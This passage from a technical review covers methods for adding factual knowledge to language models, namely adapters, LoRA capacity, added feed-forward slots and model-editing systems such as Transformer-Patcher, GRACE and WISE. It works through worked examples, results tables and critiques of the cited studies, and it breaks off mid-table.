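ERNIE's approach carried over to large models that predict the next word. KnowLA (2024) inserts a layer that combines entity vectors from a knowledge graph with the model's hidden states, and trains it together with LoRA. The older results suggest two difficulties for such designs. A large model has already learned a good deal about well-known entities, so a short vector adds less. Rare entities, where help would be most useful, tend to have few triples and mentions from which to learn a good vector.

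Many newer systems have replaced graph vectors with encoded text. According to the 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues, KBLaM, AtlasKV and SR-KI use a small frozen encoder to turn sentences into vectors. Trained projections then convert these vectors into keys and values for a large model's attention. The survey groups *Mention Memory* with these systems. In these systems, as in *Facts as Experts*, a stored item can hold a complete fact, including its relation and object, and new facts can be added without retraining.

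## Adapters trained on a body of facts

Researchers train an adapter, a small module added to a pretrained model, on many facts at once. They keep the original model frozen during this training, so removing the adapter restores it exactly. The adapter applies the same weights to every input, whichever entities the input mentions, whereas ERNIE and similar models look up a vector for each entity they find in the text.

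### Bottleneck adapters and LoRA

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, designed adapters to save storage. They wanted one copy of BERT to serve many tasks, with a few new parameters for each task. Their adapter changes a hidden state $h$ of length $d$ to

$$h+W_{\text{up}}\,f(W_{\text{down}}h+b_1)+b_2$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses $h$ to $m$ numbers, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to $d$. Each matrix has $md$ weights, and the constant terms $b_1$ and $b_2$ add $m$ and $d$, so one adapter has $2md+d+m$ parameters. In BERT-large, where $d=1{,}024$, an adapter with $m=64$ has 132,160 parameters. Every transformer layer gets two adapters, one after attention and one after the feed-forward layer. Across 24 layers, the adapters add about 6.3 million parameters, or 2% of the model. Both matrices start close to zero,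 so at first the adapter passes $h$ on almost unchanged. Houlsby and colleagues found that the model may fail to train if the adapter initially changes $h$ too much.

With adapter sizes chosen separately for each task, the average GLUE score was 80.0, compared with 80.4 for fine-tuning all of BERT-large. Each task needed new parameters equal to 3.6% of the model.

Apart from the constant terms, the adapter's correction has the same form as a feed-forward layer with $m$ memory slots, where the rows of $W_{\text{down}}$ are the keys and the columns of $W_{\text{up}}$ are the values. An adapter can therefore store facts in the same way as a feed-forward layer, though 64 slots is far fewer than the 4,096 in each of BERT-large's feed-forward layers.

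LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0+BA$ and adds no layer. If $W_0$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, $B$ is $d_{\text{out}}\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times d_{\text{in}}$, where $r$ is the rank. Together they have $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ parameters. A query projection matrix in Llama-3.1-8B is $4{,}096\times 4{,}096$, with 16.8 million weights. A LoRA of rank 16 for this matrix has $16\times 8{,}192=131{,}072$ parameters, less than 1% as many.

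At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a^{\top}$, so LoRA adds $b\,(a\cdot h)$ to the output. This is one key, $a$, with one value, $b$, but without the function $f$ that would suppress a weak or negative match. A ROME edit has the same form.

### K-Adapter

In *K-ADAPTER*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) used adapters to store knowledge, with a separate adapter for each kind. They started from RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. Their adapter is much larger than a bottleneck adapter and stands beside the model. It consists of three adapter layers, attached at RoBERTa's layers 0, 11 and 23. Each one projects its input down to 768 numbers, runs two small transformer layers of its own, and projects the result up to 1,024 numbers. If $h^{(l)}$ is RoBERTa's hidden state at layer $l$ and $a_j$ the output of the $j$-th adapter layer, then

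$$a_j=\text{AdapterLayer}_j\big([h^{(l_j)};\,a_{j-1}]\big),\qquad \text{output}=[h^{(\text{last})};\,a_3]$$

where the semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and the first adapter layer has no predecessor. One adapter has about 42 million parameters, 12% as many as RoBERTa.

Information flows only from RoBERTa to the adapter, so the adapter does not change RoBERTa's hidden states. A bottleneck adapter, by contrast, changes the input of every layer above it. Two adapters cannot affect each other either, so Wang and colleagues could train them separately. However, RoBERTa's higher layers cannot use what the adapter has learned. RoBERTa is frozen only while the adapters learn their facts. For each later task, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the system as one would fine-tune plain RoBERTa.

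The factual adapter learned from T-REx, a collection that matches sentences from Wikipedia abstracts with Wikidata triples. After dropping relations with fewer than 50 pairs of entities, Wang and colleagues had 5.5 million sentences and 430 relations. The adapter was trained to predict the relation between a given pair of entities in each sentence. A second, linguistic adapter learned grammar from a million examples by predicting which other word each word depends on.

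The table gives F1 scores for entity typing (Open Entity and FIGER) and relation classification (TACRED), and the percentage of exact matches for Quasar-T, where the model finds answers in retrieved paragraphs.

| Model | Open Entity | FIGER | TACRED | Quasar-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 76.23 | 77.83 | 71.25 | 40.83 |
| With an adapter that learned no knowledge | 76.17 | 77.90 | not reported | not reported |
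| With the factual adapter | 77.53 | 80.42 | 71.89 | 46.20 |
| With the linguistic adapter | 76.89 | 79.18 | 71.96 | 45.66 |
| With both adapters | 77.61 | 80.54 | 72.04 | 46.32 |
| RoBERTa retrained on both kinds of knowledge | 76.97 | 78.84 | 71.62 | 44.62 |

On entity typing, extra parameters alone clearly don't explain the gain, because an adapter of the same size without the knowledge training made almost no difference. (The precision of 74.47 and recall of 74.91 printed for this control on Open Entity cannot give an F1 of 76.17. A precision of 77.47 would, so the error is probably a misprint in the precision.)

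It is less clear whether the gain comes from facts. The linguistic adapter, which received no facts, did slightly better than the factual one on TACRED and achieved 90% of the factual adapter's gain on Quasar-T. The factual adapter had a substantial lead only on entity typing. It also didn't need to memorise facts for its training task, because a sentence such as "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" states the relation that the adapter has to name. The adapter can therefore learn to recognise how sentences express relations without storing who is related to whom. A control with shuffled facts, like the one Fu and colleagues ran on ERNIE, would help to show whether the gain comes from stored facts or from this skill.

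Wang and colleagues tested recall more directly, without fine-tuning, using the fill-in-the-blank probe LAMA. On the facts from T-REx, the share of right answers rose from 27.1% for RoBERTa to 29.1% with the factual adapter. With questions that are easy to answer from the names alone removed, the share rose from 20.1% to 23.0%. For "Sunshine Coast, British Columbia is located in ___", RoBERTa's top prediction was Florida and K-Adapter's was Canada.

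These gains are small for an adapter trained on sentences from the same collection. BERT-large, with no added facts, scored 33.9% and 26.2%. Wang and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa does worse because its tokenizer splits some names into less useful pieces. The gains may also be small because the adapter learned to output relations, while LAMA requires objects.

### ConceptNet and a medical graph

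In 2020, Lauscher and colleagues trained adapters in BERT on ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a virus can cause an infection. The survey *Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge* (2021) describes two versions, one trained on text made from walks through the graph and the other on sentences from Open Mind Common Sense, a corpus of everyday statements. According to the survey, 25,000 to 100,000 training steps were enough to greatly improve the model's performance on questions that need the kind of knowledge ConceptNet contains.

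*ConceptNet infused DialoGPT for Underlying Commonsense Understanding and Reasoning in Dialogue Response Generation* (2022) adapted this method for a chat model. Each walk starts at one concept and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, weighted by link strength, until it reaches a fixed length, in this case 10. An adapter can then learn from the graph through ordinary language modelling on the resulting text. In *The Effectiveness of Masked Language Modeling and Adapters for Factual Knowledge Injection* (2022), adapters trained to fill gaps in ConceptNet triples improved results on LAMA's ConceptNet questions. The adapters made up 2.1% of the model's parameters, and only a third of the relevant facts appeared in some form in their training data.

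Medical graphs are much larger. *Mixture-of-Partitions* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses 302,332 entities and 4.1 million triples from SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary. It trains adapters to predict each triple's object from its subject and relation. Unlike K-Adapter's task, this requires the adapter to recall the fact. However, a softmax over about 300,000 possible objects at every step requires a lot of computation.

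They solved this by splitting the graph into 20 parts of about 15,000 entities each and training one adapter per part. The splitting algorithm is designed to keep connected entities together, because any triple that links two parts is lost. The split kept 2.8 million triples, or 69%. For a medical task, each layer mixes the outputs of the 20 adapters, using softmax weights that depend on the current input. Fine-tuning updates both the adapters and the underlying model.

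Mixture-of-Partitions raised the accuracy of PubMedBERT, a BERT model trained on medical papers, from 55.8% to 61.7% on PubMedQA and from 35.1% to 36.3% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Using a smaller graph, with only the 20 most common relations and fewer than half the triples, raised accuracy further, to 62.8% on PubMedQA and 38.0% on MedQA. With SciBERT, another medical model, accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 57.4% to 54.8%.

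Randomly moving entities between the 20 parts made results worse even though the number of parameters stayed the same, which suggests that the content of the graph matters. But a full shuffle also cut the usable triples to 9%, so the test cannot separate the effect of poor grouping from that of lost facts.

### How much of a graph an adapter takes in

In *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022) estimated which triples ERNIE and K-Adapter had absorbed. They trained a small network to turn each entity's vector in the original model into its vector in the enhanced one, letting each entity draw only on itself and its neighbours in the knowledge graph. Attention weights that sum to 1 determine how much it draws on each.

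Suppose the network reproduces Ireland's new vector with a weight of 0.60 on Ireland, 0.35 on Dublin and 0.05 on Europe. Hou and colleagues count a triple as absorbed if its weight is above 0.1, so only the link with Dublin counts. A weight below 0.1 on Ireland itself would indicate that the model has lost its earlier information about Ireland, and a weight above 0.9 would indicate that it has learned almost nothing new.

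By this measure, both systems absorbed fewer than 30% of the triples. ERNIE did better with well-connected entities and K-Adapter with poorly connected ones. They absorbed less than 0.01% of the triples with numbers and dates. More training text did not improve absorption.

Two checks support the method. Leaving out the triples classed as not absorbed didn't hurt the enhanced models, and these models did better on test examples that involved absorbed triples. The 30% figure is less reliable because it depends on a threshold of 0.1, which Hou and colleagues chose for convenience. Since the weights sum to 1, no entity can have more than nine neighbours above the threshold, so an entity with 100 neighbours would show at most 9% absorption even if the model had learned every link. The method also doesn't take the relation into account, so it cannot distinguish "born in Dublin" from "died in Dublin".

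Limited capacity is unlikely to be the main reason adapters absorb few of the facts they are trained on. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, K-Adapter's 42 million parameters could hold 84 million bits, or about 4 million facts of 20 bits each. But reaching that rate took 1,000 exposures to each fact, and Wang and colleagues made only five passes through K-Adapter's training sentences.

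### The capacity of LoRA in bits

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity with the method of Morris and colleagues, training adapters on random strings and counting the memorised bits. The table gives results for a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps.

| What they trained | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
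| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| 190 vectors in front of the prompt | 36,000 | 0.19 |

For the same number of parameters, LoRA stored 1.5 times as much in feed-forward layers as in attention. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model, it stored more than four times as much. The stored data were random strings with no meaning, so this advantage does not depend on where the model stored related facts during pretraining. Tan and colleagues point out that a change to a feed-forward layer directly affects the prediction at a token, while a change to attention works through averages over earlier tokens.

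An adapter can store random strings even when the frozen model has learned nothing. An adapter on a model with random weights at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues let training adjust the scale of the output scores, the figure rose to 3.23, slightly above the 2.96 for a pretrained model with the same adjustment. A pretrained model starts with confident predictions about text, which the adapter has to overcome before it can save any bits on random strings.

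The training method also affects what an adapter stores. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the answers of some training examples. Ordinary training on those answers stored 92% of the secrets' bits. Training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for good answers it produces itself, stored none. The model rarely or never produced a secret by chance, so there was little or nothing to reward. An arbitrary new fact is hard to learn this way for the same reason.

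### Rank, splitting and merging

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested LoRA on a phone book of invented people and on false statements from CounterFact, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They varied the rank from 2 to 1,024 and the amount of text from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Higher ranks stored more text in total, but low ranks, such as 4, stored the most per parameter. At a given rank, accuracy held up to a certain amount of text and then dropped sharply.

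This last result seems to contradict Tan and colleagues, who found that capacity per parameter grows between rank 1 and rank 16, but the two studies probably reached different limits. A phone-book entry takes about 25 tokens, so 20,000 tokens hold some 800 entries. Ten random digits carry 33 bits, so all the numbers together carry about 27,000 bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, a LoRA on every matrix has about 2.6 million parameters per unit of rank. Even at rank 2, it should be able to store 10 million bits, hundreds of times more than it needs. Back and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps on 8 examples at a time, whereas Tan and colleagues used up to 256,000 steps with 512 strings each. The sharp drop in accuracy therefore looks like a limit on how much an adapter can learn in short training. A larger adapter raises that limit, but each increase takes more and more parameters.

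A phone book of 64,000 tokens overloaded a single LoRA of rank 32. Eight LoRAs of rank 4, each trained on an eighth of the entries, stayed accurate with the same total number of parameters. However, the comparison may also favour the small adapters because, if each trained for the full 1,500 steps, they received eight times as much training per entry as the large one.

The experiment also assumed that the system always picks the right adapter. When questions covered 15 scientific papers, each with its own adapter, choosing the adapter by the similarity between question and text removed much of the benefit. The results were sometimes worse than with a single adapter for all the papers.

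Merging several adapters reduces the risk of picking the wrong one but causes interference. Adding two LoRAs gives $W_0+B_1A_1+B_2A_2$, which applies both corrections to every hidden state. Suppose a rank-1 adapter has $a=(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $b=(2,\,0)$. For a hidden state $(1,2)$, it adds $(3,0)$ to the output whether or not the text concerns the facts it was trained on. The correction is zero only when the hidden state is orthogonal to $a$, so merged adapters have the same cross-talk as a Hebbian memory.

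Back and colleagues compared five ways of merging adapters. Simply adding the corrections failed because the total change became too large. TIES, which prunes parts of the adapters to reduce conflicts, worked best, and three adapters merged this way performed about as well as a single large one. But when they merged one to five adapters that were all relevant to the question, the answers became steadily worse as the number grew.

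The form of the training text also affected the scores. On the questions about papers, a LoRA trained in Llama on the original text scored 3.2 out of 10, and one trained on 40 question-answer pairs about the same text scored 5.9. Adding summaries, rewordings and the original text to the pairs raised the score to 6.8. LoRA always worked better on feed-forward layers than on attention, and in most tests it worked better in the first 16 layers of Llama than in the last 16. The advantage of the earlier layers fits the research on recall, since a fact added to the subject's hidden state in the upper layers may come too late for attention to pass it on.

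### Damage to what the model already knew

Attaching a LoRA to a frozen model can make it fail questions it used to answer correctly, because the LoRA changes the computation for every input. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?* They made 21,036 questions from triples in DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia, and asked the model each question with ten different prompts. The model answered 2,732 questions correctly every time and never answered 14,373 of them correctly.

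They drew between 1 and 3,000 new facts from the second group and trained a rank-1 LoRA, with about 1.8 million parameters, on the feed-forward layers. In some runs they mixed in facts the model already knew. The table gives the share of new facts learned and the number of questions that the model always answered correctly before training and never did afterwards.

| New facts | Known facts added per new fact | New facts learned | Old answers lost, of 2,732 |
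|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 409 |
| 100 | 0 | 98% | 314 |
| 500 | 1 | 99% | 802 |
| 500 | 10 | 97% | 1,134 |

The adapter learned 98% of the new facts even when there were 3,000 of them. The test reused the training questions, so this result is little evidence that the adapter could handle other wordings. The model began losing existing answers long before the adapter reached its capacity, and after training on just ten new facts it had lost 15% of the answers that had been reliable.

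Part of the loss came from the model repeating the same answers to unrelated questions. After training on ten facts, it answered "Alençon" 9,393 times. Before training, its most frequent answer was right in 661 cases. Pletenev and colleagues saw this collapse mainly when the training set was small and contained mostly new facts. After training on 500 facts, the model answered 23% of the lost questions with an answer taken from the new facts. It originally declined to answer 15% of the questions, but after training on ten new facts it declined none.

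The remedies Pletenev and colleagues tried also had drawbacks. Adding ten paraphrases per fact helped the adapter learn faster and did less damage on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Adding ten known facts per new fact gave the smallest share of worsened answers in the runs with 3,000 new facts, but the adapter then learned only 48% of the new facts within the limit of ten training passes. All these runs used rank 1 and a fairly high learning rate of 0.001, so gentler training might do less harm. Runs with a second model, Mistral-7B, showed a similar decline.

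## Adding new slots to feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer's output is a sum over memory slots, so one can make room for new facts by appending rows to its key and value matrices, leaving the old slots unchanged. Systems that do this differ mainly in whether the new slots come from text retrieved for the current question, from training on a collection of documents, or from correcting a single mistake.

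### A bank of slots is a parallel adapter

Let $K'$ and $V'$ hold the new keys and values, one per row. Because $f$ acts on each match separately, the output of the wider layer splits into two parts:

$$f\!\left(h\begin{bmatrix}K\\K'\end{bmatrix}^{\top}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\V'\end{bmatrix}=f(hK^{\top})V+f(hK'^{\top})V'$$

The first part is the original layer, and the second is a smaller feed-forward network that receives the same hidden state and adds its output to the original layer's output. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) calls such a network a parallel adapter. Houlsby and colleagues' adapter has the same two-matrix structure, but it works on the layer's output, while a parallel adapter works on the layer's input.

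Adding slots and attaching a parallel adapter are therefore the same computation. *MEFT* (2024) uses this equivalence to treat each neuron of a parallel adapter as a key-value pair, and runs only selected neurons for a given input, which reduces the data the hardware has to move. Added slots also have no special ability to hold facts, because a module of the same shape can learn to summarise or translate. Whether it stores knowledge depends on its training.

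The toy layer from earlier mapped the hidden state $h=(1,2)$ to the output $(3,0)$. Suppose we add a third slot with key $(0,1)$ and value $(0,1)$. The match is 2, so the slot adds $(0,2)$ and the output becomes $(3,2)$. The old slots contribute the same as before, but the hidden state after the layer changes from $(4,2)$ to $(4,4)$, and the probability of Paris drops from 88% to 50%. The new slot will also increase the second component of every other hidden state where that component is positive, whatever the text is about. Much of the work on added slots is about keeping them inactive on inputs they weren't meant for.

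### Kformer

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Kformer*, make new slots for every question. A search engine finds passages that share words with the question, and a second step keeps those whose average embedding has the highest dot product with that of the question. For each passage, the system averages the token embeddings into one vector $c$. In every layer that receives slots, two trained matrices turn $c$ into a key and a value:

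$$k'=W_k\,c,\qquad v'=W_v\,c$$

By default, the slots go into the top three of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers. Fine-tuning on the task trains the matrices, and new passages then require no further training.

An average ignores word order, so "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" and "Ireland is the capital of Dublin" would produce the same slot. The medical textbook passages in the main test are 55 tokens long on average, and one vector can hardly preserve more than a passage's general topic, though that may be enough to answer a multiple-choice question.

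The table gives accuracy on MedQA, where each exam question has four options and guessing would score 25%.

| How RoBERTa receives the passages | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 31.28% | 27.41% |
| As text in the input | 31.76% | 29.77% |
| As extra keys and values in attention | 31.70% | 27.37% |
| As feed-forward slots (Kformer) | 33.02% | 30.01% |

The paper lists 12,723 test questions, but this appears to be the total for training, development and test. The test set would then have 1,273 questions. On a set of that size, Kformer's lead would be three questions over putting the passages in the input as text, and about 33 over plain RoBERTa. With so few questions, chance alone can easily move a score by a point. Kformer has the practical advantage of being able to use more passages. It did best with 20 and became less accurate with more, while the input had room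 for only about ten.

Slots scored 2.6 points higher than attention. Both versions learned their projections from only about 10,000 exam questions, so the result doesn't show how attention would do with more training. Yao and colleagues also tested Social IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, with facts from a commonsense graph. Test accuracy rose from 69.26% to 71.10% with RoBERTa-base and from 77.12% to 78.68% with RoBERTa-large. Yao and colleagues did not try random passages, the control that Fu and colleagues applied to ERNIE and K-BERT.

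They did compare different layers for the slots.

| Layers with slots | Social IQA, development | MedQA, development | MedQA, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.26% | 31.28% | 27.41% |
| 1–3 | 72.51% | 31.68% | 29.30% |
| 4–6 | 72.15% | 31.21% | 27.72% |
| 7–9 | 72.10% | 34.04% | 30.32% |
| 10–12 | 72.82% | 33.02% | 30.01% |
| All 12 | 72.56% | 32.31% | 28.27% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the top layers usually work well, and link this to the semantic patterns that Geva and colleagues found there. The table supports that conclusion only weakly. Layers 7 to 9 were the best choice on MedQA and the worst on Social IQA, where the best and worst choices differed by 14 of 1,954 questions.

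### The Neural Knowledge Bank

In *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) train the slots in advance on a collection of text. They add 3,072 slots to the last decoder layer of T5-base, which doubles its feed-forward width. With hidden states of length 768, the added slots have $2\times 3{,}072\times 768\approx 4.7$ million parameters, about 2% of the model's parameter count.

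To build the training text, they retrieve three Wikipedia documents for each question in a dataset. A tagging program marks names and dates in the text. They mask one of these and train the model to restore it, updating only the bank. Afterwards, they fine-tune the model and the bank together on the task.

The first three columns of the table give the percentage of closed-book questions answered exactly. HEAD-QA consists of medical exam questions. The other columns measure how much summaries and translations overlap with reference texts.

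| Model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | HEAD-QA | Summaries | English–German | English–Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 26.3 | 29.9 | 3.7 | 30.1 | 30.5 | 28.2 |
| With the bank | 27.4 | 31.1 | 11.0 | 30.1 | 30.5 | 28.2 |
| With the bank, all parameters trained on the documents | 26.9 | 31.9 | 11.0 | 24.9 | 25.9 | 25.1 |
| T5-large | 28.5 | 31.5 | 5.0 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

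Training only the bank gave nearly the same question-answering scores as training everything, and avoided the loss of about three to five points on summaries and translations that training everything caused. This is good evidence for freezing the original weights. It does not show that attaching the bank leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, because Dai and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter on each task before measuring performance, with up to 4.5 million translation examples. That fine-tuning could have compensated for any disturbance.

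The gains on general questions are small, about 33 more correct answers out of 3,003 on Natural Questions and 21 out of 1,710 on WebQuestions. The gain on HEAD-QA is more convincing in relative terms, though it is only 32 answers out of 436. All these figures come from the best validation scores in runs with one random seed.

The training text also makes the test easier. Dai and colleagues retrieved documents for the questions in each dataset, apparently including the questions used for scoring, so the text probably contained many of the answers. The experiment shows that a bank can store part of a collection chosen for the test. A bank trained on a general collection would have to store far more to gain as much. The study also lacks a control bank of the same size trained on unrelated documents, which would have shown how much the extra parameters contribute.

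The bank's size is unlikely to limit how many facts it learns. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 9.4 million bits, or some 470,000 facts of 20 bits each. But reaching that rate took 1,000 presentations of each fact. Training on the two general datasets ran for 30,000 steps of 256 passages, which gave 7.7 million masked names and dates. That is enough to present only about 7,700 facts 1,000 times each.

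### Reading and rewriting the bank

Dai and colleagues examined 100 of the bank's values by finding the vocabulary word with the highest score for each, leaving out values whose top token was not a complete English word. For 85 values, the word named something specific, such as "Norway", "Columbus" or "1974". They also looked at the five WebQuestions questions that most strongly activated each of 100 keys. For 78 keys, at least two of the five questions had something in common, such as asking which language people speak in Egypt.

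The result for values is to be expected, since the answers in training were all names and dates. Two questions out of five is a low threshold for a pattern, especially in a dataset with many similar questions, and there was no comparison with random keys.

The researchers then changed answers by editing one value vector. For a given question, they find the bank slot with the largest coefficient and update its value:

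$$v\leftarrow v+\lambda\,(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})$$

Here $e_{\text{new}}$ and $e_{\text{old}}$ are the output vectors of the new and old answers, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the change. In the toy layer, the added slot has the largest coefficient, 2. To replace Paris with Rome using $\lambda=1$, its value changes from $(0,1)$ to

$$(0,1)+(0,1)-(1,0)=(-1,2)$$

The slot now adds $(-2,4)$, and the layer's output changes from $(3,2)$ to $(1,4)$. The hidden state after the layer becomes $(2,6)$, which gives Rome a probability of 98%.

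| Size of the change, $\lambda$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed as intended | 19.4% | 49.3% | 86.6% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Other questions whose answer changed | 0.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 4.8% |

At $\lambda=0.07$, the edit succeeded for 66 of 67 questions. The model had answered all 67 wrongly, and both the old and new answers were single tokens. Dai and colleagues measured side effects on five other questions per edit, but did not test paraphrases or apply many edits to the same bank.

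The high success rate is less surprising because the bank is in the last layer, where an edit goes almost directly into the word scores. If the slot's coefficient is $m$, the new answer gains $m\lambda\lVert e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$ on the old one, so any strongly active slot will work if $\lambda$ is large enough, whether or not it stored the old answer. The test is also a weak measure of knowledge. In one published example, the edit replaced "Maine" with "Europe" as the answer to "What places make up New England?" because "Europe" was the answer in the dataset.

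In *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) reverse the second half of this procedure. They train extra slots in the top three layers of GPT-2 to predict only the names, dates and other entities in a reply. Then they freeze the slots and fine-tune the original model on dialogue.

### Slots trained on known errors

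A bank can be much smaller if it only has to correct facts that the model gets wrong. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, first search for such facts by comparing a true sentence with false ones about the same subject. For a triple with subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$, the score is

$$\frac{P(o\mid s,r)+\alpha}{\text{average of }P(o\mid s,r')\text{ over wrong relations }r'+\alpha}$$

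where $\alpha$ is a small constant that stabilises the ratio. A score below 1 means that the model finds the object more likely after the wrong relations than after the right one. If "Hindu" is as likely in "Adi Shankara is against the ___ religion" as in "Adi Shankara is affiliated with the ___ religion", the model has probably learned only that the name and the word occur together. By this measure, T5-base had 51% of 1,000 sampled facts wrong.

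CaliNet adds slots to the last decoder layer and trains them on several wordings of each correct fact. The test uses wordings that did not occur in training. With 256 slots for 1,000 facts, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 0.9% to 71.2%. Retraining the whole model on the same sentences raised it to 78.2%. With 5,000 facts, CaliNet still corrected more than 60%.

The number of slots supports the argument against giving each fact its own slot.

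| Slots | Correct with 100 facts | Correct with 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.2% | 17.6% |
| 64 | 81.7% | 50.9% |
| 256 | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| 1,024 | 82.9% | 72.9% |
| 3,072 | 83.5% | 73.1% |

With 64 slots and 1,000 facts, about half the test answers were right, so each slot must contribute to several facts. Adding slots beyond 256 hardly helped. The remaining errors probably come from wordings that the slots did not cover.

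The corrections had little effect on ordinary questions. On WebQuestions, Dong and colleagues took 81 questions that a fine-tuned T5 had answered wrongly, trained slots on triples about the entities in them, and fine-tuned the model again. It then answered 10.8% of the 81 correctly, but its score on the other questions fell from 32.4% to 31.7%, and the total rose only from 29.94% to 30.06%. Since they had chosen only questions the model had answered wrongly, fine-tuning it again without the slots would probably have corrected some of those answers too.

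CaliNet has no rule for when its slots should be active. The keys and values are trained on sentences about the target facts, and nothing in training discourages the slots from responding to other text. The general language test doesn't reveal effects on other text, since it used the same test sentences with random words masked.

### When a correction should apply

Systems that receive a long series of corrections need to restrict each one to the inputs it concerns. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, add one slot to the last feed-forward layer for every token that the model gets wrong. Each slot has a threshold, in the form of a constant $b$ added to the match, and contributes

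$$f(h\cdot k'+b)\,v'$$

In the toy example with key $(0,1)$, setting $b=-1.5$ keeps the slot active for $(1,2)$, where the dot product plus $b$ is 0.5, and turns it off for $(2,1)$, where the sum is −0.5. Without $b$, both hidden states would activate the slot.

The key starts as a scaled copy of the hidden state that led to the error. Training then combines three losses. The first trains the model to give the right answer, and the second strengthens the key's match with that hidden state. The third, the memory loss, uses 40,000 hidden states stored from other examples and pushes the strongest of their matches with the key below the slot's activation threshold.

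The memory loss is essential because freezing the original weights doesn't protect a model if the new slots respond to too many inputs. After about 140 corrections to a question-answering model with 139 million parameters, the full method retained 99% of the corrections and 99.6% of the model's original test accuracy. Without the memory loss, it retained only 21% of the corrections and 15% of the original accuracy, although each correction had initially worked.

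In a longer run with 2,308 corrections, the method retained 97% of them, and each correction also worked for 81% of paraphrases on average. The model kept 94.8% of its test accuracy and grew by 4.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest using such slots as temporary repairs, then fine-tuning the model on all the collected errors and removing the slots.

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes GRACE, a system that compares hidden states with stored keys by distance instead of dot product. Each key is a hidden state that led to an error, and each has a radius. If a new hidden state falls within the radius of its nearest key, that key's stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the original layer runs. Because GRACE substitutes a vector instead of adding one, it is not a parallel adapter.

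Suppose a key is at $(1,2)$ with radius 1. The hidden state $(1,\,2.5)$ is 0.5 away and receives the stored value. The hidden state $(2,4)$ has a larger dot product with the key but is 2.2 away, so GRACE doesn't change it. When another error occurs near an existing key, GRACE compares the new correct answer with the stored one. If they are the same, it enlarges the key's radius to cover the new hidden state. If they differ, it stores a new key and gives each key a radius of half the distance between them, so their regions can't overlap.

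After 1,000 corrections to a small T5 model, GRACE scored 0.96 on the corrected questions and 0.69 on questions from the model's original task, down from 0.72. It needed only 137 keys because many corrections shared an answer. In a test on biographies with GPT-2 XL, where every correction was a different sentence, it needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 corrections. Searching the keys made the T5 model 1.32 times slower, and this slowdown stayed the same as the number of keys grew to about 4,500. Users can inspect or delete individual entries. But Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that each correction is isolated, so updating the answer about the latest pandemic does not update the answer about the one before it.

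### Over a thousand edits

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, keep the keys of one feed-forward layer and train a second copy of its value matrix. If $a$ is the list of coefficients, $W$ the original value matrix and $W'$ the edited copy, the output with the copy is

$$aW'=aW+a(W'-W)$$

This is the same as adding a bank that duplicates every key and whose values are the differences between the two matrices. WISE uses the copy only when the length of the extra term, $\lVert a(W'-W)\rVert$, exceeds a threshold, set to the smallest length found among the edited questions. Training increases this length for edited questions and decreases it for unrelated text. To reduce conflicts, WISE divides the edits into groups, trains a random part of the matrix on each group and merges the results.

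The table gives results for a series of question-answering edits to Llama-2-7B. The last column shows how well the model preserved its answers to unrelated questions.

| Method | Rephrased question, 1 edit | Edited question, 1,000 edits | Rephrased question, 1,000 edits | Unrelated questions, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT, edits made together | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
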